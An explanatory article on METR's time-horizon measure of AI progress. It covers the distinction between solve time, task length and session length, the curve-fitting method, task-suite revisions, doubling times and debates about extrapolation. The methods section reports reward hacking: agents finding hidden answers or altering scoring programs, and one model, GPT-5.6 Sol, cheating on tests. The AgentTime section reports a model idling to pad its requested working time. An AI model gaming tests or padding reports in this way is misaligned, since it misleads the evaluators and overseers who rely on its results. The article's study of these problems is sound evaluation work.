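# Solve Times and Task Lengths as Measures of AI Progress in Mathematics and Coding

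## What "solved in hours" can mean

Developers and testers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often describe progress in units of time. For example, a company may announce that its model solved a hard mathematical problem in a day, or can write software for thirty hours without help. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known figures. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI models the same tasks. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which each model fails half of its attempts. METR calls this length the model's time horizon.

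The horizon has grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that took a programmer about four minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By November 2026, when METR's staff published their latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Enthusiasts cite METR's chart as evidence that machines will soon match skilled people at most work, and some chief executives have changed strategy because they expect this (The Star, 2026, *How do you measure an AI boom?*). The same article notes that MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and much of the misunderstanding is about what the hours measure.

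### Basic terms

A language model produces text piece by piece in response to a prompt. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Lee dates OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to December 2024.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. It reads a file, runs a program, gets an error message and tries something else. Engineers call the software around the model its harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent, because it controls what the model reads, carries out the tool calls and schedules checks. Any timing of an agent therefore measures the model, tools and harness together.

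A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the success rate is the share of attempts that pass. An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent built on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, attempting tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So "50% success on two-hour tasks" can mean that the agent nearly always succeeds on many of the tasks and nearly always fails on many others, rather than having an even chance on each.

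### One task, five quantities

Suppose an online shop's program occasionally loses an order when two customers pay at the same instant (the case and its numbers are invented). A programming contest gives entrants 12 hours to find the fault, repair it and pass automatic tests. A skilled engineer who has never seen the program would need eight hours.

A research team starts 200 copies of an agent on the task one evening, each on its own machine. After 50 minutes one copy produces a repair that passes every test. Nobody has told the agents to stop when this happens, so all 200 keep running, including the successful one, which tidies its code. The team comes back after ten hours and finds that 30 copies have passed.

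| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve time | The elapsed time a model or group of agents ran before producing a solution | 50 minutes |
| Task length | The time a skilled person needs for the task, or would need by an expert's estimate | 8 hours |
| Session length | How long an agent kept working without human input, whether or not it succeeded | 10 hours |
| Time limit | How long the rules of a contest or test allow | 12 hours |
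| Total computing | The machine time of all the agents added together | 2,000 machine-hours |

The team could truthfully announce that AI had done a day's work in 50 minutes. But only 30 of 200 attempts passed, so a customer who ran one agent once would have had a 15% chance of getting a working repair. With 200 machines running, the team had used about 167 machine-hours by the time the first solution arrived. Without the automatic tests, someone would also have had to read as many as 200 proposed repairs to find a good one.

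If the team had rented machines half as fast, the solve time would have risen to about 100 minutes, but the task length would still have been eight hours. METR does not publish how long agents take on its tasks because the times vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the exact set-up. Task length does not depend on chip speed, though it has other sources of error, such as which people do the task.

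The time limit is different from task length, although the two are easily confused because both concern people. RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research problems that METR uses, sets time budgets of up to eight hours, as Wang and colleagues note. Its designers chose problems on which most human experts can "make progress" in a full eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Experts who make progress may not finish, and a problem with an eight-hour budget might take an expert three hours or thirty to complete.

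Total computing has no fixed relation to elapsed time. When METR evaluates a model, it runs six attempts at every task, about 1,000 in all, and these can in principle finish within about a day because they run in parallel. If each attempt lasted an hour, that day would contain about 1,000 agent-hours. Daily spending also varies widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on the company's internal use of coding agents, puts the median researcher's usage in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices and usage at the 90th percentile at $23,000, though part of the gap may come from more expensive models rather than more agents. What these bills imply about reported solutions of hard problems depends on the details of particular cases.

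### What a time horizon counts

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, restated this in a January 2026 METR post on common misreadings. He wrote that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour AIs can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time they can work independently.

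"Serial" excludes work that splits into independent pieces. If a model solves 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could have divided the problems and finished in an hour. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Fixing the lost orders in the invented contest is a small task of this kind. Two engineers would not finish it in four hours, because neither can test a repair until someone has found the fault.

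The word "replace" can also be misleading, because half of the attempts fail at the 50% point and a person still has to find out which ones. Kwa himself warns that a horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

He adds that when AIs solve tasks, they are usually much faster than humans. METR estimates that they are typically several times faster, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error, and they need to look up fewer things. A model with a two-hour horizon that succeeds at a two-hour task may therefore finish it in half an hour.

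Popular accounts often get this wrong. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, said METR's chart shows how long an AI system will "keep working on a problem before it gets lost". That is closer to session length. A reader who believed it would expect a model with a five-hour horizon to work for five hours, but a successful run on a five-hour task would normally end well before then.

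### Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 hours or 113 minutes

Two figures from 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how much session length and time horizon can differ. Anthropic released the model, now long since superseded, in September of that year. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic said that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". Headlines soon repeated the number, including Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025). METR then put the model's 50% time horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes, according to tdko, a forum user who regularly posted METR's findings and who noted that the result was slightly behind GPT-5's.

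The first number is about sixteen times the second. Some readers concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. One person replying under *tdko's shortform* said the result had lowered their trust in the company's publicity, and pointed out that anybody could make a much older model "work" for 30 hours by slowing down its output. The objection is fair in that session length alone doesn't show how much got done, but it doesn't show that either number is false.

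Anthropic's 30 hours measthe machine's time, while METR's 113 minutes measure a person's. On its own, this difference makes the two figures harder to reconcile. If the agent worked four times as fast as a person, 30 hours of steady and successful work would equal 120 human hours, or three working weeks, and the gap would grow from sixteenfold to more than sixtyfold.

Success rates explain more of the difference between Anthropic's claim and METR's number. Anthropic reported that its model had stayed focused through a long run, which is a weaker claim than completing the task. It did not say how many attempts it had made or how many succeeded, and its statement would be true even if only one long run in ten had gone that way. METR's horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half across a large set of tasks, so the same model will sometimes succeed on much longer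 tasks.

The 30-hour run may also have consisted of many shorter tasks. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the model spent the time building an entire software application with minimal oversight; the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes it as a Slack-style workplace messaging app. Such an app has a login page, a list of channels, a search box and dozens of other parts, many of which might take a programmer an hour or two each. An agent that builds them one after another can work for a very long time without doing any single task much beyond its horizon. Anthropic's *Key improvements over Sonnet 4*, a page of technical documentation, supports this explanation, since it says the model makes steady advances on a few tasks at a time. Anthropic's announcement doesn't break down the run, though, so this is the likeliest explanation rather than an established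 one.

Some of the hours may also have gone into mistakes. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from a run's actual length, and note that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. They describe an agent that had to ask a colleague where some code was. It asked the wrong person, then spent the remaining 81 turns of the run reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, all of which count towards the length of the session.

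The choice of measure affects how fast progress appears to be. Anthropic claimed about seven hours of autonomous work for Claude Opus 4, released four months before Sonnet 4.5, and METR measured its horizon at 80 minutes. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the claimed session length rose more than fourfold, while the measured horizon rose by about 40%. Neither ratio deserves much weight, because Kwa puts the usual uncertainty of a horizon at a factor of about two in each direction (somewhat less when comparing models with each other), and the session lengths came with no stated uncertainty. In late 2026, Rodriguez still used the 30-hour run as a milestone to show how far Claude had come in two years.

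### Asking an agent to work for longer

Session length also depends on how long the user asks the agent to work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) added an instruction to each of 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, telling the agent to work for a full 20 minutes, five hours, or another set time. The requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, and each agent tried every task at three different durations. A timer outside the agent's reach recorded when it stopped.

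GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of autumn 2026, ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers reviewed and could classify, the agent explicitly paused and let time pass after it appeared to have finished. An observer who knew only the start and end times of those runs would have recorded long sessions of autonomous work.

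Fable kept time poorly because it mostly ran for as long as the task needed. When the requested time grew sixteenfold on the same task, Fable's running time only about doubled, while Astra's grew twelvefold. Fable's running time increased much more with the requested time on open-ended jobs, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when the researchers asked for 10, 40 and 150. Building an application is also open-ended, so the length of a session like Sonnet 4.5's may depend a good deal on the agent's instructions.

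## How METR turns human working times into a time horizon

The length of an agent's session depends partly on what its user asks for. METR's time horizon avoids this problem because it is based on how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success on a task to the time people need for it. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's well-known chart plots these horizons against the models' release dates.

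### Choosing the tasks

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds. In one, the model sees four file names, including "credentials.txt", and has to pick the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these tasks to measure models from before 2023, since its other tasks take people at least about a minute.

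Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection of problems in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. They range from about one minute to about 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the model has to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another using sample files, then write a program that does the conversion. In an eight-hour task, it has to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast.

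The remaining seven tasks are RE-Bench's open-ended problems in machine-learning research. One of them is to make a script that fine-tunes a language model run as fast as possible without changing what it does. METR counts all seven as eight-hour tasks, since that was the time the experts were given. The problems have no natural end, so success means reaching a set score.

Kwa and colleagues criticise benchmarks whose designers keep only the problems that current models fail, because this biases the comparison with people. METR instead chose most HCAST tasks for their realism, and it wrote the SWAA questions before seeing any model attempt them. People completed every task at least once, which showed that the instructions were sufficient. METR also keeps most of the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident.

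A program scores every attempt. Many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, and where the score is continuous, METR sets a threshold for passing. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run thousands of attempts, but it restricts the suite to tasks whose results a program can check.

### Timing people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone already familiar with the code might need much less time.

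For the 2025 paper, METR used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. To calculate this, it multiplies the times together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of successful attempts.

Suppose four people try a task. Three finish, in one, two and eight hours, and the fourth gives up after ten. Only the successful times count, so the fourth person has no effect on the result. The geometric mean of the other three times is the cube root of 16, or about two and a half hours, while their ordinary average is three hours and 40 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. It also suits the later steps, which treat the difference between one and two hours as equal to the difference between four and eight.

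Some tasks have no reliable human time, usually because they take days and few people can spend that long on them. For these tasks, METR uses experts' estimates or the time someone took during quality checks. Such estimates are common among the longest tasks. Whether estimated or measured times are a good guide to difficulty is a separate and large question.

### Running the models

METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for a new model and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool that returns its output in the wrong form. It then runs the model several times on every task in a separate test set, with limits on both time and the amount of text the agent may produce. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

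Before fitting anything, METR looks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the intended work, for example by finding the hidden answers on the test machine or altering the scoring program. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and decide the final score.

Those decisions can affect the estimate more than anything else. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found more cheating by OpenAI's mid-2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other model it had tested publicly. The model's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considers none of these values reliable. The range is so wide partly because the model passes most of the suite, so a few disputed runs on the longest tasks determine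 where the curve crosses 50%.

METR also keeps groups of similar tasks from dominating the result. For instance, HCAST includes several tasks about making crossword puzzles that differ mainly in grid size. A model that can make one crossword can probably make another, so nine such tasks provide much less information than nine unrelated ones. METR calls each group a task family and reduces the weight of tasks in large families. In its published code, each task's weight is divided by the square root of its family's size, so nine crossword tasks together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

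### Fitting the success curve

The data for one model now consist of a human time for each task and the model's record of passes and failures. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

log-odds of success = b × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the task length and *h* is the 50% horizon, both in minutes. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. They are zero when success and failure are equally likely. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the log-odds are about 1.39.

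When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, which is why *h* is the horizon. The slope *b* is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The fitting program searches for the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

METR's approach borrows from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. They usually estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the same set of answers. METR instead takes task difficulty from the human times, so it only has to estimate the two numbers that describe the model.

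Solving the formula for *t* gives the task length for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is the 50% horizon divided by 2 to the power of 1.39/*b*, so METR doesn't run a separate test for it. Because the two horizons come from the same curve, a poor fit would distort both.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, a difference of about 3.42 doublings. The log-odds of success fall from 1.39 at the 80% horizon to zero at the 50% horizon, so *b* is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41.

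With this slope, halving the length of a task multiplies the model's odds of success by about one and a half. The odds are even at the horizon of 289 minutes, about 1.5 to one at 145 minutes, and about 2.3 to one at 72 minutes. A one-hour task is 2.27 halvings below the horizon, which gives log-odds of 0.93 and a predicted success rate of about 72%. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings above it, which gives a predicted success rate of about 43%.

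GPT-5 had a steeper curve. On the same suite its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon 25 minutes, as tdko reported when METR published them. These values give a slope of about 0.56, and the two curves then predict the following success rates:

| Task length | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 27% | 43% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 22% |

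Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. On one-hour tasks, the failure rate fell from about 34% with GPT-5 to 28% with Opus 4.5, a much smaller improvement than you might expect from the 50% horizons. The models differed mostly on tasks of several hours, where Opus 4.5 still failed more often than it succeeded.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was unusually large for Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally about a fifth of the 50% ones. At that ratio, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of 135 minutes, about the same as GPT-5's.

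A flat curve can also lead to odd results. In *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum discussion of the Opus 4.5 estimate, one participant pointed out that, by another's explanation, a version of Claude that had done better on 15-second tasks would have received a *shorter* 50% horizon. A two-parameter curve can behave this way because failures on very easy tasks flatten it. If the model solves most of the suite, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so fewer of those failures would shorten the horizon.

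Another comment in the thread estimated the model's real 50% horizon at 190 to 210 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 29 minutes. Those values would leave the predicted success rate on a one-hour task almost unchanged, at about 70%, but would lower the rate on an eight-hour task from 43% to about 35%. METR later used a larger task suite and estimated the 50% horizon at 320 minutes, which did not support the comment's lower figure.

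The formula also explains why METR publishes no 99% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the curve reaches 99% at a task length of about seven seconds. This doesn't show that the model is unreliable on everything longer, because one badly written question among the short tasks could change the figure substantially. METR similarly says that broken tasks would heavily affect a 99% estimate, and that a useful one would need many more very short tasks with accurate human times.

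### Estimating the uncertainty

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on resampled versions of the same data. Each repetition draws task families at random, and may draw one family several times and another not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task, fits a new curve to the resampled data, and records the horizon. After many repetitions, METR publishes the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons as its interval.

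Opus 4.5's interval on the original suite ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). The upper end was 4.4 times the estimate, while the estimate was only about 2.6 times the lower end. The interval is lopsided because the suite had just 14 tasks of eight hours or more. A resampled data set with few of the long tasks that the model failed could put the 50% point almost anywhere above them.

The interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks METR included and how the model's attempts went. The resampling keeps the human time for each task fixed, so the interval doesn't account for errors in those times and is too narrow in that respect. When two models attempt the same tasks, much of the chance variation from task choice is common to both, so METR may still be able to tell which model is better even if their intervals overlap.

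### Fitting the trend

To estimate the trend, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and the doubling time is the number of days the fitted horizon takes to double. The line describes the frontier, so models that were well behind the leaders at release have little effect on it.

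In the January 2026 estimates, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase in 32 months, or about six and a half doublings, which is roughly one every five months. METR's own line for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months. The figures differ because METR's line also uses the models in between.

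The starting date matters even more. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 scored 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the March version, so by this measure there was very little progress during 2023. A line that begins in 2024 leaves out most of that flat stretch and is steeper, with a doubling time of 89 days. Both figures come from the same suite and largely the same models.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

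By late 2025 the best models were solving most of TH1. In January 2026 METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, and changed the description, the human time or both for 53 others. Many of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the human times for the rest.

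The extra tasks narrowed the intervals. The upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also changed, even for models that hadn't. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5, from 138 minutes to 214, and by 29% for OpenAI's o3, from 94 minutes to 121. It rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and fell by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4.

Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, but they tend to be lower for old models and higher for new ones. This makes the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling time is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. However, that interval shows how far the result might move with an entirely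 new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, although METR had revised some of them. The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new.

METR changed its software at the same time. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built itself and used for the earlier tests, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the original tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 after the move, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, although METR didn't find a statistically significant difference in its scores. On the new tasks, the two systems gave nearly identical horizons for the three models METR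 compared. METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation between runs explained most of the revisions, and the software a fairly small share.

METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some would have needed a different harness, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. TH1.1 therefore has no values of its own for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the trend line from 2019 uses their TH1 values. This is one reason the long-run doubling time barely changed between the suites, at 196 and 197 days.

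### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty it adds when fitting a curve so that a few strange results can't make the curve extreme. The correction may have lowered GPT-5's horizon, which was 214 minutes in January and which Lee gives as about three hours in April.

All the January figures, including the doubling times, predate the correction, so small differences between them and later values may come from the correction rather than the models.

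Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the next model to top the chart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." GPT-5.2 had led two months earlier with an estimate about half that of Opus 4.6. The apparent doubling could be partly a statistical accident, because the interval is so wide.

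In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder notes. METR had already explained in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed longer tasks, because the tasks used in the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less.

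### TH2 and MCI

METR published its next suite, TH2, with its 20 November 2026 update. TH2 added tasks that experts estimate would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some of the new work calls for judgment about research, and the models did worse on it than on coding.

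The TH2 figures here come from press reports of the update. Faisal takes the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, as well as a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, from the technology news site The Information. A work week means about 40 hours, since METR counts a month of work as 167 hours.

This 40-hour horizon was measured on TH2, while Opus 4.6's 12 hours were measured on TH1.1. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which is more than half a doubling, and TH2 changed the mix of tasks more deeply. The models came out about seven months apart, so the increase from 12 hours to 40 would imply a doubling time of about four months. That is close to the reported 3.6 months, but the agreement is weak evidence because the suites differ. A fair comparison needs both models' results on one suite.

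Kinniment and colleagues also use a second model, called MCI, in the November report, and describe its method in a separate appendix from the checks on the time horizon. The work week is a task length and the 3.6 months describes how fast task lengths grow, so both are time horizon results, not MCI scores.

### Horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The TH1 and January values in this table are METR's, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column has values METR published after the March correction. In that column, the values for GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 are Lee's rounded figures from April 2026.

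| Model | Year | TH1 | TH1.1 in January 2026, before the correction | Later value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | About 4 min (TH1.1) |
| o1 | 2024 | – | – | About 40 min (TH1.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | About 3 h (TH1.1) |
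| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | – | – | About 12 h (5.3–66 h) (TH1.1) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | – | – | At least 16 h (TH1.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | – | – | 11.3 h to over 270 h, unreliable (TH1.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | – | – | About one work week (TH2) |

Values in different columns aren't directly comparable. Within the January column, the growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is far too large for any of the known errors to explain. Even the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval is about 25 times the top of GPT-4's. The order of neighbouring models is much less certain, and from Opus 4.6 onwards the TH1.1 figures show little more than that the models had reached the limit of what the suite can measure.

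### Doubling times

METR's doubling times differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they cover different periods. The last column of this table converts each doubling time into one year's growth, assuming a constant pace.

| Suite and date of estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TH1, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
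| TH1, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| TH1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| TH1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | Since 2019, with TH1 values before 2023 | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
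| TH2, November 2026 | Not given in press reports | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Press accounts sometimes confuse these estimates. Newsroom America writes that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper gave seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023. A reader who took it as the original figure would conclude that the pace had hardly changed by November 2026, rather than nearly doubled.

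Compared with the 89-day doubling time, 3.6 months (about 110 days) would even suggest a slowdown. None of these comparisons is reliable, because the suite changed each time and the periods differ. The strongest evidence of faster growth comes from comparing periods within a single suite. On both TH1 and TH1.1, the doubling time since 2024 is about half the doubling time since 2019 or shorter, although METR gave no intervals for the estimates since 2024.

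## Three readings of the rising figures

METR's horizons have grown more than threefold a year since 2019, and probably faster since 2024. People disagree about what this growth means. Some treat it as evidence that general capability is growing fast, and they extrapolate the trend. Others, including several of METR's own researchers, think the growth is real but the measure is rough and covers a narrow kind of work. Critics think METR's chart reveals little about what AI systems can do, or misleads people about it, though not all of them deny that AI is progressing quickly.

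### The case for extending the line

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, has called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". (The quotation comes from an opponent, Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*.) The argument for extrapolating has four premises:

1. Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, with no sign yet of levelling off.
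2. Human working time is a lasting unit, which still works when models have outgrown any particular benchmark.
3. Other indices show the same pattern, so the growth isn't peculiar to METR's tasks.
4. Whatever drives the growth will last for at least a few more years.

If all four hold, AI systems will soon complete projects that take skilled people months, including much of the research that improves AI.

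The first premise has good support. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a fixed date. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said her team hadn't expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line", according to The Indian Express. METR also considered a logistic trend, but there was no slowdown from which to estimate its ceiling. A ceiling could still exist, because a logistic curve looks exponential until it starts to flatten.

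Second Thoughts explained the unit's appeal in spring 2025. Models soon get nearly full marks on an ordinary benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but couldn't have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Measuring how long tasks take people puts easy and hard tests on one scale, so a trend line can continue from one test to the next.

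The usual comparison for the third premise is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, points out that ECI scores also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. This agreement makes it unlikely that METR's choice of tasks alone produced the speed-up. But ECI also consists of benchmarks, so if models improve faster on benchmarks than at ordinary work, both measures will share that bias.

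*METR Time Horizons* argues that, with horizons doubling every three and a half months, at least one of three things must be true. The first is that models could reach top scores on METR's and Epoch's benchmarks without reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do most of what a skilled person can. The second is that the pace will slow a lot in 2026 or 2027. The third is that AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

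The post itself predicts a slowdown. It attributes much of the recent growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and predicts that this training will take up so much of companies' computing power that they can't keep expanding it as fast. Its median estimate for AGI is still only three years away. If horizons double every three and a half months for two years, they grow about 116-fold, compared with 11-fold at the old seven-month pace. Even if the old pace then returned, models would be about two years ahead of the earlier trend. An extrapolation can therefore give short timelines without assuming that the current pace will last.

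Growth could also continue because AI speeds up its own development. The main evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to three times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.) METR judged that AI's help with research probably explains most of the acceleration.

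Anthropic's position is more conditional. Naam reports that the company says AI has sped up growth on its internal capability index and will soon double its pace of progress. But METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. This matters for extrapolation because companies can't keep raising spending at this rate for long. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that doing so after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

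The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier after METR's assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the group's estimate.

### Real growth on a narrow set of tasks

The clearest statement of the more cautious position is Kwa's METR post of January 2026. Kwa still believed in the core results of the 2025 paper, but he thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. He stood by these conclusions:

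- The time horizon combines benchmark results with human times to give an intuitive measure of AI capability compared with people.
- Individual horizons are imprecise, but they range over several orders of magnitude, which is enough to infer the rate of improvement on software and research tasks.
- The most important results are the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the year in which a straight extrapolation reaches one month of human work, which is 2030. The exact horizon of any particular model matters much less.
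- METR collected enough data for this main result, but not for some secondary analyses or comparisons between subsets of tasks.

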